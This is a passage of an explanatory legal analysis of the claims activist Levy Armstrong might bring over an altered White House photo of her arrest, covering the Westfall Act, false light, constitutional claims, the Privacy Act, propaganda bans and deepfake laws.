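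Suing the staff member personally wouldn't avoid the libel exclusion. The Westfall Act of 1988 lets the attorney general certify that an employee was acting within the scope of the job. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant, and the exclusion ends the case. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that the law can leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

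A judge can review the certificate, but courts interpret the scope of a job broadly. In *Council on American Islamic Relations v. Ballenger* (2006), a congressman explaining to a reporter why his marriage had broken up had accused a Muslim civil rights group of raising money for Hezbollah. The appeals court in Washington held that he was doing his job, because talking to the press is part of it. Posting pictures on the White House account is much more clearly part of the communications staff's job.

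Nobody has ruled out that a supporter outside government made the picture and sent it in. The Westfall Act wouldn't protect that person, but Levy Armstrong would first have to find them. As a well-known activist, she would probably also have to prove that they knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That would be easy, since they presumably started with a photo in which her face was calm.

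Proving that the tears damaged her reputation would be harder, because crying during an arrest isn't disgraceful. Many states allow a separate claim, called false light, for false portrayals that are highly offensive, even if they aren't defamatory. That claim would suit this picture well, but Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to recognise it in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998).

If the prosecution fails, she may have a better claim over the arrest than over the picture. The Tort Claims Act allows some suits for false arrest and malicious prosecution by law enforcement officers, but Micko's finding of probable cause would be a serious obstacle.

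### Constitutional claims

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar injury in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had put Edward Davis's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters" and sent it to hundreds of shops, although no court had convicted him. The justices held that damage to reputation alone doesn't deprive anyone of liberty or property under the Constitution. A plaintiff has to show that the defamation came with a further loss, such as a job or a legal right. Levy Armstrong lost her liberty for a night, but because of the arrest and the prosecutors' attempt to keep her in jail, not because of the picture.

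She could instead claim that the White House retaliated against her for her speech. Courts ask whether the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking out, and they rarely find that mockery by officials is enough. Even if she met that test, she could not win damages, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation against speech. A court could still, in theory, order the White House to delete the post if she showed that it had broken a legal duty to her.

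The darkened skin might support a claim of racial discrimination, but the woman in the photo would need evidence that someone darkened it because of her race. It is still unknown whether the darkening was deliberate.

### The Privacy Act and bans on propaganda

The Privacy Act of 1974 offers limited help here. It restricts how federal agencies disclose their records about people and requires reasonable care over accuracy. But courts don't count the president's immediate staff as an agency, and in *Wilson v. Libby* (2008) the appeals court in Washington noted that the Act doesn't cover the president's office. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security are agencies, so a claim about how the arrest footage left their files is conceivable, but it would concern the release of a true picture rather than the alteration. The woman in the photo would also have to show a financial loss, because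 the Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that the Act doesn't compensate people for distress.

Congress also regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies the ban mainly to self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda, where an agency hides that it is the source. The altered photo isn't covert in this sense, because the White House hid the edit but put its own name on the photo. The auditors could perhaps call the caption partisan. Even then, the ban gives Levy Armstrong no right to sue, and the auditors' opinions don't bind a court.

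### Deepfake and disclosure laws

The Take It Down Act, the best-known federal law on deepfakes, covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to the altered photo, in which Levy Armstrong is fully dressed. The act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the person shown. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

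Minnesota's deepfake law comes closer to covering the photo. One part of it covers sexual images and another covers deepfakes meant to influence elections. The altered photo would probably meet the election part's definition of a deepfake, which depends on whether a reasonable person would believe that someone did a thing they never did. But the offence also requires an intent to hurt a candidate or sway a vote, within set periods before a convention or election, whereas the White House was gloating about an arrest. A state that prosecuted federal officials for an official post would also face a challenge to its power to do so. X Corp. sued in 2025 to overturn the election part of the law.

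Other disclosure laws put the duty on companies. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden disclosures into the images their tools make. Those disclosures might help someone trace an edit, but the law doesn't require the person who posts the picture to say it was altered.

The January post does not appear to have led directly to any bill. A general law requiring labels on altered pictures would face First Amendment objections, because the amendment protects satire and many false statements. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after it was challenged by the man who made the fake Kamala Harris campaign video that Musk had reposted.

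Congress would have more freedom to regulate the government's own accounts, because the First Amendment protects people from the government and probably gives the White House no right to resist a labelling rule. The president's lawyers would still object that Congress was interfering with how he communicates. The law would also have to let someone outside the administration enforce it. Otherwise, the president's own attorney general would decide whether to act against a White House post.
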